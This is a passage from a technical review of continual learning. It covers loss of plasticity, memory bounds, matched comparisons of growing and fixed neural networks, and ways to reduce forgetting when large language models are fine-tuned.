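| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

A model ten times larger lasts about 6.7 times as long before the predicted decline. The last two rows extrapolate beyond the models tested, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite independent evidence that one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after training on more than 2 trillion tokens. Han and colleagues trained their models on 20 or 140 tokens per parameter. A model trained once at those ratios is far from the predicted decline, but one that keeps learning for years could reach it.

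The measured effect was so small that differences between the languages often hid it. The usual signs also predicted it poorly. For example, the model with 12 million parameters declined most, yet its share of inactive units did not grow after the fifth cycle.

Abrupt changes of task make the decline worse. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next and found much less loss of plasticity than when they switched tasks abruptly. They argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so gradient descent can follow them. But small networks still got worse under gradual change in a test by Dohare and colleagues that flipped one input bit at a time. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a decline in models trained on all eight languages mixed together. It came later for one of them, a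 27-million-parameter model, which took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages arrived in turn.

### The big world hypothesis

Resets and penalties can keep a network able to learn, but they don't add capacity. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that for many problems no fixed capacity is enough. According to the research institute Amii's (2023) account of a talk by Javed, their big world hypothesis holds that the world is often orders of magnitude larger than the learner, which couldn't represent the best solution even with unlimited data. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes the same situation as a small agent in a big world.

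If the hypothesis is right, a network with spare capacity for its first tasks will use it up as the stream continues. At 4 bits per parameter, the upper estimate for language models, a model with a trillion parameters can hold 500 gigabytes. A stream that brings one gigabyte of new, incompressible information a day would fill it in 500 days, and doubling the network would add another 500 days.

Javed also argues that methods that work in over-parameterised networks can fail in a big world. The linear theory of forgetting, for instance, assumes that one set of weights fits every task, but a network in a big world has no such set.

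A learner that is too small to store everything it needs does better if it keeps learning. Suppose it can store only one number and has to predict a value that switches between 0 and 1 every 30 days. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. If the learner instead predicts the previous day's value, it is wrong once every 30 days, and its average squared error is about 0.03. A larger learner could store the whole pattern and make no errors.

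*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises this idea by representing the learner as a program that runs inside its environment, much as a pattern of cells can act as a computer in Conway's Game of Life. The environment always has more capacity than anything inside it, so a learner of any size, including one that grows, faces a limit. The paper proves this for a learner whose goal is behaviour that is complex but still predictable from its own experience. Under that goal, any learner that stops learning does worse than it could. In the experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain this behaviour, while deep linear networks did better as they got larger. A model that only has to sort images into ten fixed categories has a much smaller world and may never run short of capacity.

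### How much memory does a continual learner need?

*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) proves how fast the required memory can grow. The learner goes through $k$ tasks in order. It can draw unlimited examples from each task, but it can carry only its memory to the next one. At the end, its error rate must be at most $\varepsilon$ on every task. A single function fits all the tasks, so they never contradict each other.

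Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng show that for some classes of functions, any such learner needs memory of the order of

$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}\ \text{bits},$$

where $b$ is the number of bits in one example. The number $d$ measures how varied the functions are, by the largest set of examples that they can label in every possible way. Since learning one task takes roughly $d/\varepsilon$ examples, this is about as much memory as storing a training set for every task.

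A simplified version of their proof shows why the learner needs so much memory. Suppose a building has 10 doors with 5 locks each, and every lock has 50 possible keys. Each of the first ten tasks shows the right keys for one door. The last task shows only wrong keys for a single door, and the learner must then tell right keys from wrong ones at that door. This requires knowing only 5 right keys, but the learner didn't know in advance which door would be tested, so it had to remember all 50 right keys or, at the end, a long list of wrong ones. A small network could represent the answer, but a learner with so little memory could not find it in one pass through the tasks.

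On a second pass, the learner already knows the door and can memorise only its 5 keys. For the general case, Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng give a method that makes $c$ passes and needs about $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c}\,db$ bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 tasks and an allowed error of 10%, the multiplier of $db$ is 1,000 in the one-pass bound, about 32 with four passes and about 4 with ten.

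They take the one-pass result as a sign that new tasks need new parameters. But the bound applies to bits in any form, including stored examples, masks and spare weights, so a fixed network that starts with enough bits also satisfies it. The bound is also a worst case, derived from tasks designed to be hard to compress. Tasks that share most of their structure, such as recognizing different animals in photographs, may need far fewer bits.

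### Repetition, expired knowledge and physical limits

Real data streams often repeat. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng point out that robots and self-driving cars may routinely return to similar environments, which gives them something like extra passes over the data. Replay imitates this, although the stored examples take up memory. But repetition doesn't protect plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave their models new text in the same eight languages in every cycle, and the models' plasticity still declined.

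Some knowledge also expires, such as an old tax threshold. If each task matters only until ten more have arrived, a learner needs room for only about ten tasks, however long the stream becomes. But it is difficult to recognise what has expired. Continual backpropagation discards what the network has not used recently, so a network that learns all summer could forget how to drive on snow.

A growing network can postpone these choices, but every part it adds needs memory and computation. Under the one-pass bound, its memory must grow in proportion to the number of tasks, so on any real machine it will eventually run out of room. If the machine can hold a network ten times the size of the first one, an engineer could have started with one that size. Once the growing network reaches that limit, both have to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new.

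## Which does better when both are given the same resources?

A useful test of growth compares what a growing network and a fixed one learn under the same limits. Many reported gains from growth come from comparisons in which the growing network ends up larger. One example is DER, by Yan and colleagues, which adds a feature extractor for every group of new classes. On CIFAR-100 in ten groups, the added extractors raised average accuracy from 61.84% to 73.26%, and a temporary second classifier raised it to 75.36%. The best competing method, which replays stored images, reached 69.46%, but it had 11.2 million parameters throughout, while DER without pruning averaged 61.6 million. With 50 groups, DER led by about 8 points but averaged 285.6 million parameters, about 25 times as many as its competitor. These figures don't show how much of the lead came from growth and how much from size.

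### What a matched comparison holds equal

Experimenters comparing a growing network with a fixed one have several resources to match. Even if the two end up the same size, the growing network can need more memory during training. DER's extractors, for example, are small only after pruning, so the machine must have room for each new one at full size while it trains. Stored examples also take up memory, and they matter a great deal to replay methods.

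Two networks of the same final size can use different amounts of compute. Suppose a network starts with one part and adds another for each new task. Over ten tasks, it uses 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 units of compute, where one unit is running one part for one task. A network that has ten parts from the start uses 100 units, almost twice as much. To use the same compute as the growing network, it could have only 5.5 parts.

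The step size needs to be tuned separately for each network size because the best value depends on the number of units. Suppose a network's output is the sum of $m$ weights, each attached to a unit that outputs 1. If the output is too high by $e$, one gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared error lowers every weight by $\eta e$ and the output by $m\eta e$, which leaves an error of $(1 - m\eta)e$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a network of 10 units removes the error in one step. In a network of 40 units, the same step produces an error three times as large in the opposite direction. An experimenter who tunes the step size on a small network and reuses it for a large one could mistake the effect of a bad step size for a weakness of large fixed networks.

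### Stored networks against stored images

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, convert networks into images so that they can compare DER with replay at equal memory. The network they use for CIFAR-100, a ResNet-32, has 463,504 parameters of 4 bytes each. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels takes one byte per pixel and colour, so one network takes the space of

$$\frac{463{,}504 \times 4}{3 \times 32 \times 32} \approx 603 \text{ images}.$$

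The ImageNet experiments use a larger network, ResNet-18, but the images are also larger, so the network takes up only as much memory as 297 of them.

On CIFAR-100 in ten groups, DER ends with ten networks and 2,000 stored images, which take up 23.5 MB in all. In the same space, a replay method can keep one network and 7,431 images. The extra images raised the average accuracy of iCaRL, a replay method, from 62% to 70%.

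The table gives the accuracy on all classes at the end of training. The methods in each row had equal memory. WA uses plain replay, penalizes changes to the network's outputs on old classes, and rescales the classifier's weights. MEMO, Zhou and colleagues' own method, adds only the last layers of a network for each group. DER stored 2,000 images in every test except the last, where it stored 20,000.

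| Classes and how they arrive | Memory | Images stored by replay and WA | Plain replay | WA | DER | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups of 5 | 41 MB | 13,466 | 58.8% | 61.0% | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 groups of 10 | 23.5 MB | 7,431 | 55.6% | 59.3% | 60.3% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then 10 groups of 5 | 25 MB | 8,035 | 56.2% | 60.5% | 59.8% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then 5 groups of 10 | 16 MB | 5,017 | 53.2% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 63.7% |
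| ImageNet, 50 classes, then 10 groups of 5 | 756 MB | 4,970 | 51.3% | 58.0% | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet, 10 groups of 100 | 3,297 MB | 22,672 | 39.4% | 43.2% | 58.3% | 57.4% |

On CIFAR-100, DER ranged from 3.7 points behind WA to 1.9 points ahead. It did worst with 20 groups, where the replay methods could use the memory taken up by DER's 19 extra networks to store more than a quarter of the 50,000 training images. On ImageNet, DER led by 12 and 15 points.

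Part of this difference comes from how many images fit in the memory that a network takes up. In the largest test, the replay methods could store only 13% more images in place of DER's extra networks. But they had about 2.5 times as many images as DER in both the 16 MB test on CIFAR-100 and the 756 MB test on ImageNet, and DER led by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 12.3 on ImageNet. The networks and the images both differed between these two tests, so the tests don't show which one made DER's lead larger on ImageNet.

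The exchange rate also depends on how engineers store the weights and images. If they keep each weight in 2 bytes, a ResNet-32 takes up only as much memory as about 302 images, which favours growth. Compressing the images favours replay.

The same conversion casts doubt on the original DER results. Yan and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and its 11.2 million parameters take as much memory as about 14,600 images. Four extra extractors would therefore need more memory than the whole training set, and unpruned DER ended with nine extra ones. A learner with that much memory could have kept every image. Yan and colleagues report an upper bound of 80.41% for a single extractor, well above DER's 75.36%.

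This objection does not apply to their pruned version, which was smaller than its competitors on average and nearly as accurate as the unpruned one. However, Zhou and colleagues found that pruning barely reduced the number of parameters and made the results worse. The pruning code was not public, and they left pruning out of their comparison. So whether DER beats replay with a small memory depends partly on a pruning step that a second group could not reproduce.

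DER did badly with very little memory. At 7.6 MB, the space for one ResNet-32 and 2,000 images, it had to use ten networks of two convolutional layers each, which learned even the first group of classes poorly. From 12.4 MB upwards, ten 14-layer networks were enough to make it competitive.

The table also omits the most important comparison, a single larger network. The replay methods used all their spare memory for images rather than a wider or deeper network. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues replaced some of those images with a deeper fixed network of 44, 56 or 110 layers. At 23.5 MB, the benefit of more images levelled off, and a larger network made better use of the memory. At 12.4 MB, they found no consistent pattern. The replay results at the larger memory sizes therefore probably understate what a fixed network could achieve.

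### Adding only the last layers

MEMO was motivated by an analysis of DER's extractors. Zhou and colleagues trained ten of them on CIFAR-100 and compared their features with centred kernel alignment. The extractors' features were very similar after the 5th of a ResNet-32's 15 blocks but differed after the last. The early layers also had smaller gradients and changed less during training. Nine of DER's ten copies of the early layers were therefore largely redundant.

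MEMO keeps one copy of the early layers and adds a new version of the last five blocks for each group of classes. After ten groups, it has 3.62 million parameters, compared with DER's 4.63 million. The saving is modest because the last blocks hold about three quarters of the weights, but it frees enough memory to store 1,312 more images. With those images, MEMO beat DER by 1.2 to 5.3 points in five of the six tests. In the sixth and largest test, the saved memory held only 666 images on top of the 20,000 already stored, and MEMO was 0.9 points behind.

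Zhou and colleagues also tried copying the last ten blocks instead of five. This was slightly more accurate when both versions had the same number of images, but less accurate when both had the same memory.

Freezing the old versions of the last blocks always helped. Freezing the shared early layers was better than continuing to train them only when the network first learned more than about 20 classes. With fewer, the early features were not general enough. The threshold comes from CIFAR-100 alone, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it may differ elsewhere.

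### Wider layers and extra layers

In MEMO, growth helps at equal memory, but other evidence for growth is weaker when a fixed network receives the same treatment. Zhao and colleagues tested SparseGrow, their method of widening layers while freezing important weights, on twelve scrambled-digit tasks. PackNet, Mallya and Lazebnik's pruning method, and AdaptCL, an earlier method from Zhao's group, were among its competitors and also protect old weights, but they never grow the network.

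| Method | Grows? | Average accuracy after 12 tasks | Accuracy just after learning each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 45.6% | 98.2% |
| Ordinary training, wider layers | Yes | 46.3% | 98.2% |
| AdaptCL | No | 50.2% | 73.4% |
| PackNet | No | 51.6% | 97.9% |
| SparseGrow | Yes | 52.6% | 71.5% |

The last column is calculated from the reported figures by adding back eleven twelfths of the average drop on earlier tasks. Widening alone gained 0.7 points. SparseGrow gained 2.4 points over AdaptCL, the closest method to SparseGrow without growth, and 1.0 over PackNet, which must be given the number of tasks in advance.

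SparseGrow also forgot much less than ordinary training, but largely because it learned each task less well. Its accuracy on a new task was slightly lower than AdaptCL's, although growing is meant to make room for new tasks. The experiment used only one random seed, so a gap of one or two points may be due to chance.

On DomainNet, four collections of photographs, clip art and sketches, SparseGrow's lead was much larger, at 62.4% against 46.4% for the best competitor. All the competitors in that test were widened too, so the result shows that SparseGrow's way of growing was better than plain widening, but the test didn't compare it with a fixed network.

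*Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks* tests extra layers on a simulated robot that has to find the source of a smell. The network starts with one hidden layer of 64 units, adds another when learning stalls, and then prunes the older ones. It did best with three layers, when the robot found the source in 196 of 200 test episodes (98.0%), and later in 94 of 100 new ones. But it had already succeeded in 191 of 200 (95.5%) with a single layer. The 98.0% is also the best of nine tests along a single training run in which the success rate swung widely, falling to 40.5% between two tests above 95%. The fixed network used for comparison had only one hidden layer, so it was smaller as well.

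In further experiments on CIFAR-10 images, a video game and a small language model, the fixed network did have the growing network's maximum depth, and its loss was less stable than the growing network's. Both networks used the same step size. The fixed 12-layer language model's loss never settled, which may only mean that the step size was wrong for it. Each experiment also used a single dataset or game, with no sequence of tasks.

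### Experts added at a matched size

Fixed networks can do better than growing ones early on and worse later. Kim compared a small fixed network with several small growing ones, setting their widths so that all ended with about the same number of parameters. Kim split Tiny ImageNet into ten chunks and trained each network for 50,000 steps after each new chunk arrived. The earlier chunks stayed available, so the experiment measured how well the networks kept learning, not how much they forgot.

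The fixed network, which had its full size from the first chunk, started out as the most accurate. Its accuracy then fell, and it ended below Kim's Dynamic MoE, which adds experts to the network's upper layers at every chunk. Dynamic MoE started lower but kept almost exactly its initial accuracy to the end, as long as it added two or four small experts each time instead of a single large one. Growth alone did not maintain accuracy, which also fell with Chen and colleagues' widening, a progressive network, and a method that freezes old parameters and adds new ones. Accuracy was measured on the training images, so the results show which networks could still fit their data, but not which would do best on new images.

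Kim then trained agents on Craftax, a video game whose stages look different and demand different skills. One agent had two experts per layer for all one billion steps. Another had one expert per layer for the first half and two for the rest, and it ended with a higher score than both the first agent and an ordinary full-size network. Kim suggests that a network that starts with all its capacity wastes some of it on the early stages. Extra size can't explain the result, because the growing agent had less capacity for half the training. However, the agent grew only once, and the experiment used only three random seeds.

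### Units that divide and die

The most careful matched comparison comes from Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*. They let units divide and die during ordinary training according to a fixed budget, which they call a nutrient after the limited chemicals that growing nerve cells compete for to stay alive.

Every 100 training steps, the output units share out a budget $B$ equally and pass it down through the layers. Each unit divides what it has received among the units below in proportion to how much it uses them. If $\sigma_j$ is the supply of unit $j$, $\bar a_i$ the average activity of unit $i$ below it, and $W_{ij}$ the weight between them, then unit $i$ receives

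$$n_i = \sum_j \sigma_j\,\frac{u_{ij}}{\sum_k u_{kj}}, \qquad u_{ij} = \bar a_i\,|W_{ij}|.$$

Suppose two units each have a supply of 1. The first draws three quarters of its input from unit A and a quarter from unit B, and the second draws half from each. A then receives 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 and B receives 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. These amounts always add up to the budget, here 2, so A can gain only what B loses.

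The rule removes a unit if its running average falls below one threshold, and may divide it if the average rises above another. In some experiments the thresholds were 0.05 and 1.5. New units can't be removed for their first 3,750 steps, and they train with a step size three times as large. The rule uses activities and weights, not the loss, so a poor learning rate can't trigger growth in the way Raghunathan and colleagues warn about.

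The budget limits the size of the network because the average share in a layer of $N$ units is $B/N$, which shrinks as the layer grows. In a control without a conserved budget, each unit's supply depended only on its own use. On one long stream of tasks, all 15 control networks grew until a layer reached the storage limit of 768 units. With the conserved budget, the same settings gave 175 to 256 units per layer.

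A new unit takes a share $\lambda$ of its incoming weights from its parent, and the rest are random. At $\lambda = 1$ it is a near copy of its parent, as in Chen and colleagues' widening. At $\lambda = 0$ its incoming weights are all random and its outgoing weights are zero, like the units that continual backpropagation uses to replace little-used ones.

Jin and Li compared the growing network with fixed networks of two sizes, its final size and its peak size, and tuned the step size separately for each. Growth had to beat both to count as better. They chose all settings on one set of random seeds and ran the final comparison on five others. They also ran a control, random turnover, which copies every death and division of a growing network but applies them to units picked at random. This separates the effect of new units from the effect of choosing well which ones to replace.

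### Eight hundred tasks

One stream consisted of 800 scrambled-digit tasks. The networks had three hidden layers, and the growing one started with 300 units in each. Jin and Li tested every batch before training on it, so the score measures how quickly a network learns the current task and gives no credit for remembering old ones. These are the results with the Adam optimiser:

| Network | First 20 tasks | Last 20 tasks |
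|---|---|---|
| Growing | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Fixed, at the two matched sizes | 93.8% and 94.2% | 90.9% and 91.1% |
| Fixed, at the starting size | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Random turnover | 93.8% | 92.8% |

The growing network started slightly behind the best fixed one and finished 4 points ahead. It grew from 900 units to 1,488 by about the 100th task, then shrank to 1,230 as its lead widened.

With SGD, which takes plain gradient steps without Adam's rescaling, the growing network started with 100 units per layer. It began 2.1 points behind the larger of the matched fixed networks, caught up after about 200 tasks and ended 2.3 points ahead.

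In this stream, accuracy was highest when new units inherited nothing. After 200 tasks with Adam, it was 94.5% at $\lambda = 0$, 93.4% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 90.8% at $\lambda = 1$. Scrambling the pixels makes what a parent unit has learned about its inputs useless, so a copy has to unlearn it first.

### When old knowledge stays useful

A stream in which nothing carries over between tasks suits a method that keeps replacing units, so Jin and Li also built a mixed stream of 2,000 tasks. Handwritten digits, letters and Japanese characters keep returning, though each task reassigns the classes to the outputs. Pictures of clothing and scrambled images each appear for only one stretch of 200 tasks. The table gives accuracy on the returning material in the last tenth of its tasks, along with the growing network's lead over each competitor in percentage points.

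| Optimiser | Inherited share $\lambda$ | Growing network | Lead over fixed, final size | Lead over fixed, peak size | Lead over random turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | 93.21% | +1.25 | +0.82 | +4.82 |
| Adam | 0.5 | 93.41% | +1.59 | +1.31 | +0.15 |
| Adam | 1 | 93.16% | +1.25 | +1.12 | +0.53 |
| SGD | 0 | 92.73% | −1.17 | −1.17 | +6.61 |
| SGD | 0.5 | 93.91% | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.17 |
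| SGD | 1 | 93.50% | −0.24 | −0.42 | +0.12 |

With Adam, the growing network beat both fixed networks at every setting, by 0.8 to 1.6 points, but with SGD it at best tied them. Jin and Li had chosen this stream from six candidates partly because fixed networks trained with Adam got at least one point worse over its course. With SGD, fixed networks did not get that much worse on any of the six, so there was little decline for growth to correct.

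The growing network was also more easily disrupted. With Adam, its accuracy on the returning material fell by 1.9 to 2.4 points while the scrambled images were appearing, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 for the fixed network. The growing network's accuracy took 62 to 75 tasks to recover.

### Optimiser, stream length and fresh units

The gap between Adam and SGD probably arises because more units stop working with Adam. On the mixed stream, Adam left 68% of the units in the fixed network's second layer and 51% in its third layer inactive, compared with 32% and 23% for SGD. With growth, at most 4% were permanently inactive under either optimiser. Jin and Li suggest that growth mostly makes up for capacity that Adam wastes, but they did not test this explanation.

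If it is right, changing the optimiser may be a simpler remedy than growing the network. The most accurate networks on the mixed stream were fixed ones trained with SGD, at up to 94.0%, while the best growing network with Adam reached 93.41%. SGD's advantage was larger in another experiment, in which a network with 300 units per layer trained on five kinds of image and then mostly saw two of them. On those two, the fixed network reached 93.92% with Adam and 96.15% with SGD. Switching on the growth rule with a budget of 100 raised Adam's accuracy by 1.16 points and saved compute by reducing the weights in use to 60%, but switching to SGD without growth raised accuracy by about twice as much.

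The same experiment shows that replacing units can reduce accuracy on rare images, in this case a third kind that returned in only one task out of 20. With SGD and a budget of 50, the growing network matched the fixed one on the common images with 31% of the weights, but its accuracy on the rare kind was 5.0 points lower. A fixed network of the same reduced size, trained from the beginning, lost only 2.1 points. A unit that is useful in one task out of 20 can starve between those tasks. Jin and Li reduced the loss to 2.8 points by storing starved units and reactivating them when they would receive an average share, which raised the weights in use to 39%.

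SGD did not stop the fixed networks from declining in the 800-task stream, where each task scrambled the pixels again. The fixed network was ahead after 100 tasks, level with the growing one after 200, and behind after 800, so the winner depended on the length of the test. Kim's fixed network showed the same reversal over ten chunks. Most comparisons between growing and fixed networks are too short to show such a reversal, although networks that decline for other reasons may fall behind sooner or later than these did.

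The 800-task results with Adam also help separate the effect of extra units from that of fresh ones. The fixed network of the starting size ended at 88.6%, and a fixed network as large as the growing one reached about 91%, a gain of roughly 2.5 points. Random turnover, which changed in size as the growing network did but kept supplying new units, reached 92.8%, about 1.7 points more. Choosing which units to replace added another 2.4 points.

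Fresh units helped more than these steps suggest when the network was small. After 200 tasks, one growing network with 222 units reached 93.1%, while a fixed network needed 1,200 units and eight times as many weights to reach 92.5%. On the mixed stream at $\lambda = 0.5$, almost the whole gain with Adam came from new units, since random turnover did nearly as well as the rule. But at $\lambda = 0$, where the rule replaced about 96 units per task, picking them at random left the network well below the fixed ones, so new units help only if they don't replace units the network still needs.

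Continual backpropagation gives a network fresh units without growth, but Jin and Li did not test it or any other way of keeping a fixed network plastic, not even weight decay. The growing network may therefore have an advantage only over a fixed network that does nothing to stay plastic. Their networks were also small, with three fully connected hidden layers and greyscale input images of 28 × 28 pixels. Experiments on larger networks would need to include a fixed network of the same peak size that resets its units at a comparable rate. If it did as well as the growing network, the advantage would come from the fresh units, and an engineer could get it without changing the network's size.

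## Do large pretrained language models need new parameters for new knowledge?

A network with three small hidden layers, like those of Jin and Li, can run short of capacity or working units within a single experiment. A large language model, by contrast, has billions of parameters and may have learned from trillions of tokens before its developers train it further on new material. This further training is called fine-tuning or, when it uses large amounts of plain text, continual pretraining. Large models forget too, but that alone doesn't show that they need more parameters. If a different training method lets a model of the same size learn the new material and keep its old abilities, the model already had enough capacity.

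### How many facts fit in a model

The estimate that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which Marek and colleagues take from Allen-Zhu and Li and from Morris and colleagues, counts bits because facts differ in length. Suppose a fact is the birthplace of a named person, and there are 1,024 possible cities. Picking one city takes 10 bits, or the capacity of 2.5 to 5 parameters. A million such facts would fill 2.5 to 5 million parameters, which is less than 0.1% of a model with 8 billion. (This leaves out whatever the model needs to recognise a million names.)

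The model can use that capacity only if pretraining left it free. Marek and colleagues note that developers who want the best model for a given training cost use about 7 to 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. These small models are therefore the most likely to have no free capacity.

### Penalising changes to old predictions

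In the Spanish experiment of Marek and colleagues, a penalty on changed predictions showed whether a small model was full. It adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_t p_{\text{old}}(t)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}(t)}{p_{\text{new}}(t)}.$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new text, and $p_{\text{old}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(t)$ are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assign to token $t$ coming next in a piece of old text. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. If the original model assigned 90% to "Paris" and 10% to "Lyon", and the fine-tuned model assigns 50% to each, the sum is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37.

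Marek and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on different amounts of English. With a weak penalty, every model reached a target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the models pretrained longest did not reach the target within 100 passes through the data. The researchers also compared models of different sizes that had all reached the same loss in pretraining. The small models failed in the same way, and the larger ones forgot less.

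In a further experiment, models of various sizes were trained on general web text and then on mathematics. Larger models forgot less with or without the penalty, but the penalty reduced forgetting much more than extra size did. So some of these models did lack capacity, but in most of them this explained only a small part of the forgetting caused by ordinary fine-tuning.

The penalty needs old text, which developers may no longer have. A language model can generate this text itself, because it learned to imitate its training data. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model and had it generate text, prompted only with the marker that opens a document. They also taught a 2-million-parameter model four tasks in turn: adding, reversing, sorting and adding modulo 1,000. Ordinary training erased the model's ability to do the earlier tasks. Adding self-generated examples of those tasks to the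 training eliminated the forgetting.

The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released model with about a billion parameters. When Marek and colleagues trained it on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, the penalty almost eliminated the drop in its performance on three tests of science and general knowledge. They had no direct measure of how full each model was, so in all their experiments they inferred it from the model's size and pretraining loss.

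Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, but only up to a point, and a tenth of the rate needed about ten times as many steps. Mixing in text that the models had generated themselves let them train at a high learning rate without the usual forgetting.

### Damage done by the optimiser

Much of the forgetting in one common situation comes from weights that the new data hardly uses. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much their loss rose on English and code. The damage concentrated in the output embeddings, a table with one row of weights for every token the model can produce. The score of token $t$ is the product $h \cdot w_t$ of its row and the vector $h$ that summarises the text so far. If $p_t$ is the probability the model gives the token, the gradient for its row is

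$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - 1)\,h \ \text{ if } t \text{ is the correct next token, and } \ p_t\,h \ \text{ if not.}$$

Suppose the English word "harvest" never appears in the Korean text. Its row never receives the upward push for a correct token, only the downward one. Each push is tiny because $p_t$ is tiny, but they all tend to point the same way. Adam's rescaling then magnifies them, because it divides a weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant $\epsilon$. For a gradient that always equals $g$, the step is therefore

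$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g| + \epsilon}.$$

With the default $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a gradient of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ produces 83% of a full step, and a gradient 200 times larger, $10^{-5}$, produces 99.9%. The row for "harvest" therefore moves almost as fast as weights that are learning Korean.

Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings only. The small gradient in the example then produces 0.05% of a full step, while the rest of the network trains as before. In seven of the eight models, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean about as well as before. The smallest model collapsed at its best learning rate and benefited only at lower ones. At least that share of the forgetting in the other seven can't have come from a shortage of parameters, because the change adds none. Repairing the rows after training recovered less than 5%, so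 the change has to be made during training.

Developers can estimate the risk of forgetting in advance by counting how many tokens in the old text are rare or missing in the new text. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, these tokens made up 34% of the old text when the new text was a collection of mathematics, and training on it raised the loss on old text by 0.04. The share was 56% for a collection of code, which raised the loss by 0.08, and 63% for the Korean text, which raised it by 0.66. An increase of 0.66 means that the probability of the correct next token fell by about half on average.

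How to reduce forgetting depends on the data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two models on English instructions, which contain few new tokens, most of the forgetting was in the body of the network, where the same weights hold old abilities and learn new ones. Slowing the updates to these weights reduced forgetting in both models, but one model also learned less.

### Larger models and longer training

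Pythia is a family of models that differ in size but trained on the same public data, so it suits a test of scale. These are the results for 40 million tokens of Korean:

| Parameters | New tokens per parameter | Rise in loss on old text, ordinary training | Rise with larger $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million (lower learning rate) | 0.247 | 1.45 | 0.39 |
| 410 million | 0.099 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
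| 1.4 billion | 0.028 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 12 billion | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Forgetting looks almost negligible in the two largest models. But every model received the same amount of text, so the largest had about a seventieth as many new tokens per parameter as the smallest. Han and colleagues therefore continued the training of the two largest to 160 million tokens. Between 40 and 160 million, the rise in loss grew from 0.24 to 0.31 in the 6.9-billion model and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the 12-billion one. (The figures at 40 million differ from the table because these longer runs followed a different learning-rate schedule.)

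They conclude that large models postpone forgetting instead of avoiding it. The increase supports this, but size may still have reduced forgetting. At 160 million tokens, the 6.9-billion model had received 0.023 new tokens per parameter, nearly as many as the 1.4-billion model in the table, and had forgotten about a third less. It also used a lower learning rate, which by itself reduces forgetting, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of the learning rate. Longer training increased forgetting far more in a small model. Training on code raised the old loss of the 410-million model by 0.08 after 40 million tokens and by 1.27 in a separate run of 400 million tokens.

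Fine-tuning on worked solutions can do much more damage. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on step-by-step answers to science questions. They tested the models before and after training on five earlier abilities: graduate-level science, general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and following instructions. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, subspace tuning, which restricts where in each weight matrix the model can learn.

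Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Each part measures how much of the input lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_i$ and sends the result along the direction $u_i$. Subspace tuning protects the strongest 99% of these directions. If $U$ and $V$ hold the protected output and input directions and the optimiser proposes the change $\Delta W$, the method applies

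$$(I - UU^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I - VV^\top),$$

which leaves the protected parts exactly as they were. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, only 41 directions on each side remain free. The update can then vary in 41 × 41 = 1,681 ways, compared with 16.8 million without the restriction.

| Parameters (billions) | Change in earlier abilities, ordinary | Change in earlier abilities, subspace | Science accuracy, ordinary | Science accuracy, subspace |
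|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | −30.4 points | −8.0 points | 69.5% | 67.1% |
| 4 | −36.5 | −3.6 | 73.4% | 80.4% |
| 8 | −33.9 | −0.9 | 76.1% | 85.4% |
| 14 | −37.7 | −0.9 | 78.0% | 86.5% |

Models of every size lost 30 to 38 points under ordinary fine-tuning, so being larger did not prevent the loss. Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that larger pretrained image models forgot less even under ordinary training, but their tasks changed the models much less than five passes through long written solutions. With the restriction, the three larger models learned more science and lost almost nothing, which shows that they had room for the new knowledge that ordinary training did not use.

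The smallest model lost 8 points even with the restriction, possibly because it had too little spare capacity. Protecting 99% of a smaller matrix leaves fewer free directions. Pretraining may also have used more of the smallest model's capacity. If all the sizes trained on the same text, as is common within a family of models, it had received about eight times as many tokens per parameter as the largest in the table.

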